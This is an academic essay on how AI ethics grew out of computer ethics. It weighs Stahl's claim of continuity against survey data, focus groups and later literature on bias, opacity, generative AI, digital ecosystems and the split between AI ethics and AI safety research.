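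Even a perfect count of papers would not show what worries people inside or outside universities. In November 2019, Gordon and colleagues asked 55 people directly, in five groups: one from industry, two of academics and two of citizens. Each group spent about half an hour on each of three open questions, the first of which was what ethical concerns its members had about new technologies. The moderators suggested no topics.

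Privacy came up in all three kinds of group, as one would expect from the survey. So did "consequence scanning", in which developers try to work out the worst that their software could do. This is close to the first step of AREA. Gordon and colleagues judged that researchers had written less about some other topics, such as how computing affects the environment, how anyone can enforce ethical standards, and what training particular groups need. Citizens, for example, wanted help for parents and older people, and wanted offline services to continue for those who prefer them.

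This tests the 2016 survey only indirectly. Gordon and colleagues compared the discussions with their own review of work from 2014 to 2019, which concentrated on data, AI and pervasive computing, so some topics may have looked neglected because the review did not cover them. Some of the concerns had also grown since 2012, the last year of the survey's sample. The participants were not a cross-section of the public. The organisers recruited them through their contacts and by word of mouth, more than four fifths of the citizens had a degree, and only one of the 22 was over 50.

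People from industry and citizens both worried about machines replacing human workers, but Gordon and colleagues do not list this among the academics' concerns. Employment is also missing from the survey's leading issues, even though Bynum had given work its own heading in 2001. Gordon and colleagues did not investigate why the groups differed, and 23 academics in Dublin cannot represent a whole literature. But academics write most of the papers that a survey like this one counts, so if they worry less about losing their jobs to machines, employment will probably appear less often in the count.

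## How Stahl later placed AI ethics in the line of computer ethics

In a 2021 article, Stahl compares computer ethics with the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), a debate that became prominent in the mid-2010s. He calls each a discourse, meaning a body of debate with its own participants, topics, theories and venues. The fear that machines will replace human workers is as old as computer ethics. Stahl recalls that the editor of *Metaphilosophy*'s 1985 special issue expected this to be the field's central concern, especially in tasks that need judgement.

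Stahl accepts that one could plausibly see AI ethics as part of computer ethics or an extension of it. He claims only that the two differ to some degree in practice.

### Five comparisons

Stahl first compares the scope of the two fields. In the early 1980s it was fairly clear what a computer was, so computer ethicists spent little time on definitions. AI is harder to define because the term covers both machine learning, in which programs find patterns in large sets of data, and artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical technology with human-like abilities across many fields. Two papers on the ethics of AI can have almost nothing in common if one is about a program that scores loan applications and the other is about artificial general intelligence.

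Privacy, security and the wider effects on society carried over from computer ethics to AI ethics. Machine learning also raises questions about transparency, accountability, bias and discrimination, because it needs a lot of data and people find it hard to see how it gets from input to output. Ownership became less prominent as a topic. Computer ethicists had argued at length about whether software should be common property, but Stahl thought that subscription services such as Netflix had largely settled how people pay for content, although the right to profit from the data that users leave behind was still in dispute.

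Disputes over content have since returned. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, an overview of programs that produce text and images, Klenk (2025) asks about consent and ownership when companies train such programs on the work of people who receive little or nothing for it. Mason asked much the same in 1986 about doctors whose knowledge went into expert systems. The similarity helps Stahl's case for continuity, even though he thought the topic had faded.

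The theories changed more. Computer ethicists had relied on the standard philosophical theories, while writers on AI favour lists of principles, such as transparency or fairness, that a project should respect. Stahl traces this to biomedical ethics, which has established procedures for applying principles and whose practitioners had become interested in computing. He adds that the approach is disputed even within medicine. Machine-learning researchers also joined the debate, notably through FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, as did lawyers, who treat many of the issues as matters of human rights.

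The proposed solutions changed accordingly. Professionalism became less visible, perhaps because AI is at best a "sub-profession" of computing. Teaching and value-sensitive design remained among the proposals. The biggest difference was in legislation. Computer ethicists had some influence on data protection and intellectual property laws, but legislators never gave computers in general as much attention as they were giving AI by 2021, when the European Commission proposed a regulation for it. Stahl suspected that some company codes and industry associations were attempts to prevent such laws.

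Finally, Stahl compares the importance and impact of the two fields. Computer ethicists repeatedly asked whether their field was needed, while writers on AI mostly take the importance of their subject for granted. Governments also write about the ethics of AI by name, which they never did with computer ethics.

Stahl based this comparison on textbooks, overviews and well-known articles, so it is an experienced insider's reading rather than a quantitative analysis. He mostly describes change in theories, solutions and impact. His conclusion that the ethics of AI is to a significant degree a continuation of computer ethics therefore depends heavily on continuity in the topics, for which he cites the 2016 survey.

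### Did the topics stay the same?

Stahl reads the survey as a sign that the topics are stable, so he is not surprised that so much continued into the AI debate. But if the survey's sample ended in 2012, as the class summary has it, the survey can show at most that the topics were stable until then, not what happened in that debate, which took off some years later. Müller also dates the first conference on the ethics of AI to 2012.

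A better test is to compare the survey's leading issues with later writing on AI. Müller also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, whose text dates largely from 2020. His headings are privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, the effects of autonomous systems, machine ethics, artificial moral agency and superintelligence. Privacy comes first, as it did in the survey, and the entry still covers the old question of whether a machine can be a moral agent. Employment is listed separately again, but professionalism, consent, research ethics and identity no longer are.

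Müller calls opacity and bias "central issues" in the ethics of data, yet neither was among the survey's nine leading issues. Nor was accountability, although professionalism covers part of it. *Ethics of AI* (2021) reviews 27 articles on principles for AI, of which 17 include transparency, 16 privacy, 15 accountability and 14 fairness. According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Franzke found in 2022 that transparency, privacy and accountability dominated a set of 70 guidelines. Of the four leading principles in the 2021 review, only privacy was also a leading issue in the survey, though a count of principles is not quite a count of issues, since anyone drawing up principles is likely to include transparency.

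The concerns are older than these labels. Moor's example of American Airlines' reservation system involved both bias and opacity, and Mason's story of the bank and the stamped coupon book is about accountability. Bias, opacity and accountability were present in the computer ethics of the 1980s, were not on the survey's list of leading issues for 2003 to 2012, and then became central to the debate about AI. There is some continuity here, but these changes in prominence make "largely stable" a poor description.

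Müller gives more weight to novelty in his history of digital ethics. He agrees that many issues predate computers, noting that a Prussian postal order protected the privacy of letters in 1712. But he argues that technology drives ethics, and lists bias, transparency, manipulation, automated decision-making and existential risk among the issues that arise only with robotics and AI.

The airline case shows that this claim is too strong for bias, but the source of the bias has changed. Somebody had written the rule that favoured American's flights, and a court could order the airline to reveal it. A machine-learning program can pick up a bias from its data without anyone having chosen it, and Müller notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even an expert will typically not know what pattern the program has found. There may then be no written rule that a court could order anyone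 to reveal.

Klenk also sorts issues into old and new. He thinks responsibility, privacy, bias and exploitation are familiar, but he sees no clear analogue in earlier discussions of AI for the questions of who counts as the author of a generated text, what relationships people form with machines, and how machines influence people. He opens with a woman who has confided for years in a friend who turns out to be a chatbot. The chatbot had once become forgetful and shallow, until someone fixed the fault.

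Klenk describes users who grieve after a software update, which does seem new. Weizenbaum would have recognised much of this, but the people who confided in ELIZA did not depend on a company that could change the program overnight. Authorship may be Klenk's best example of a new problem. He discusses an argument that people who write with AI can still be blamed for its mistakes but earn less praise for its successes. Moor's questions about who owns a program and Mason's about who owns expertise do not cover that problem.

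### From devices to ecosystems

Stahl thinks both fields are wrong to organise themselves around a piece of technology, because ethical problems arise when people use technology in particular organisations and societies. He therefore proposes studying digital ecosystems, meaning the technologies, people, organisations and rules that affect one another. Business researchers had used the term since the 1990s, with little attention to ethics, and the European Commission had adopted it for its AI policy. Stahl had already worked with a similar idea in ETICA, which treated technologies as socio-technical systems.

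Klenk's chatbot shows what might change when the unit of study is the ecosystem rather than a single technology. Someone who studies only the chatbot will ask whether it gives bad advice or leaks secrets, while someone who studies the ecosystem will also ask about the company that sells the app, the supplier that trained the model, the regulator that enforces privacy law, and the counsellor with a six-month waiting list. Perhaps the chatbot became shallow because the supplier switched to a cheaper model. Possible remedies then include a duty to warn users before an update, a right to move one's conversations to another service, and more money for counselling, which few people would think of if they looked only at the software.

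Such a wide unit could blur responsibility. If the woman follows the chatbot's advice and comes to harm, the app company can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the way the company set up the model, and both can blame her for trusting it. Klenk already finds it unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users of generative AI. Müller adds that people must identify the responsible legal entity before they can enforce their privacy rights, and a longer list of contributors will not make that easier. The metaphor also has a drawback, since companies own and design most of what is in a digital ecosystem, whereas nobody is in charge of a pond.

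Stahl could rightly answer that the complicated network of suppliers exists whether or not anyone studies it, and that people who look only at the chatbot may blame the wrong company. But listing everyone who contributed to a harm does not settle who should be held responsible. That also depends on what each party knew, what it promised and what it could have changed, which are questions ethicists and lawyers have long asked about duty and responsibility.

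Stahl says that the problem of defining AI "loses its urgency" once people study ecosystems, but they then have to define where an ecosystem ends, and any company they leave outside it escapes attention. Four years later, in *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*, Stahl and Winter (2025) were still asking who the members of an ecosystem are, on what grounds its decisions are made and how anyone enforces them.

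### A warning about harm

That article appeared in August 2025 in *Communications of the ACM*, the association's magazine, when Stahl took over its ethics column from Susan Winter. They write that many issues in the ethics of AI "overlap previous discussions". They cite Stahl's own 2021 article for this, so the column adds no new evidence for continuity.

Stahl and Winter also criticise the AI debate. They welcome the larger audience and the rapid move towards guidelines, organisational structures and laws, but observe that in discussions of AI the word "ethics" mostly refers to harm. Because harm calls for prevention, ethics may be reduced to risk management. That would leave out the wider debate about what is right or good, the study of dilemmas with no perfect solution, and the attempt to reconcile people whose views and interests conflict.

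A company could measure how many users become dependent on a companion chatbot and redesign it until the number falls. This would be worth doing, but it would leave open whether simulated affection has a place in a good life, and whether a lonely man who knows that he is talking to a chatbot should be free to choose it. In this respect the column is consistent with the survey's call for responsible research and innovation, which also involves asking whether a project is worth doing, whereas risk managers usually assume it will go ahead.

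*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) provides some evidence that the debate has narrowed. It used software to sort 235 articles from two AI ethics conferences into topics. Transparency and accountability accounted for 85 articles, explanations for 72, fairness and bias for 49, and ethics, morality and norms for only 29. The last group's share had fallen over time. However, the software sorted the articles by vocabulary, so it could have put a careful argument about right and wrong under fairness because the author used that word throughout.

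Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, read the titles and abstracts of 1,775 papers from the same two conferences, FAccT and AIES. They labelled risks and "mitigation strategies", whereas Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt had labelled ethical issues and theories. They did so because they wanted to compare these papers with research on AI safety, but these are still terms from risk management.

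Stahl and Winter ask computing professionals to join the public debate, and invite readers to comment or fill in a questionnaire. Their appeal returns to the professionalism that Stahl had found fading in 2021, but it is a rather mild remedy for the problem they describe. Professional bodies can do more than host discussions. According to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), the ACM's US technology policy committee insisted that fairness requires explainable systems, and its guidance influenced policy discussions in healthcare and finance.

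Stahl also co-wrote *The ethics of ChatGPT*, whose subtitle describes ChatGPT as "an emerging technology". He had studied emerging technologies in the ETICA project more than a decade earlier.

### Two statements from 2021, five years on

In 2021 Stahl described AI as, among other things, "a hype and an academic fashion". He did not deny its importance, but he expected attention to peak and then move to another topic. The consultancy Gartner had made a similar prediction in 2019, placing digital ethics at the "peak of inflated expectations", with disillusionment due next. Müller thought this was wrong because AI policy was only just beginning.

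So far Müller has been closer to the truth. *Whose fairness?* (2026), an analysis of 692 papers on bias in AI, shows that output grew gradually until 2021 and then jumped, reaching 145 papers in 2023. Work on language models was one of the two main causes of the jump. Stahl gave no date, so his forecast may yet come true. Fashion has arguably also changed within AI, as generative models took over from programs that sort and score people. Klenk wonders whether the ethics of generative AI will "cannibalise" older specialist debates, such as that about search engines. But Stahl expected the label "AI" itself to go out of fashion, as "computer" had, and this has not happened.

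In the other statement, Stahl wrote that questions about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "do not figure prominently in current policy-oriented discussions". This described the discussions of the time and is no longer true. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Axios headlined its report "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". A dialogue is far from a policy, but it shows that governments are now taking up the subject.

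A comparison by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh complicates the idea of a single line from computer ethics to the ethics of AI. They set their ethics papers beside 1,780 papers on AI safety, a field whose concerns include catastrophic risks and self-improving systems. Safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts, and many work at specialised laboratories. Both groups care about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Unlike the ethics papers, however, the safety papers use the vocabulary of catastrophe and do not discuss methods for involving the people affected.

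The two groups also seldom discuss each other. Three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model for this part of the reading, and they chose the papers partly by where they appeared, so their selection method itself produced some separation. Even so, AI safety looks like a discourse of its own, if a discourse is defined by having its own participants, topics and venues.

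Superintelligence has little place in Stahl's five comparisons, because he treated it as a long-term topic at the edge of AI ethics. It also has no obvious origin in the literature that he, Timmermans and Mittelstadt surveyed. Its closest precedent in the history of computer ethics is Wiener's warning about a fast machine with the wrong goal.
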